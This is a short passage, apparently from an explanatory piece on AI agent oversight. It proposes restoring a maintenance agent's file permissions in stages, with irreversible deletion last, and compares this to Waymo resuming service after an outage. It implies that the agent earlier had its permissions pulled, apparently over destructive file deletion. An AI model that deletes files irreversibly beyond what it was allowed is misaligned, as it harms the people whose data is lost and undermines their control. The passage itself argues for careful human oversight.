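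Permissions can return in stages. Waymo resumed its service the day after the outage, except in areas that still had no power. The maintenance agent could likewise start on the machines that have passed every check, first moving files to the holding area and later deleting those with tested backups. Permission to permanently delete files without a backup should return last, if at all.
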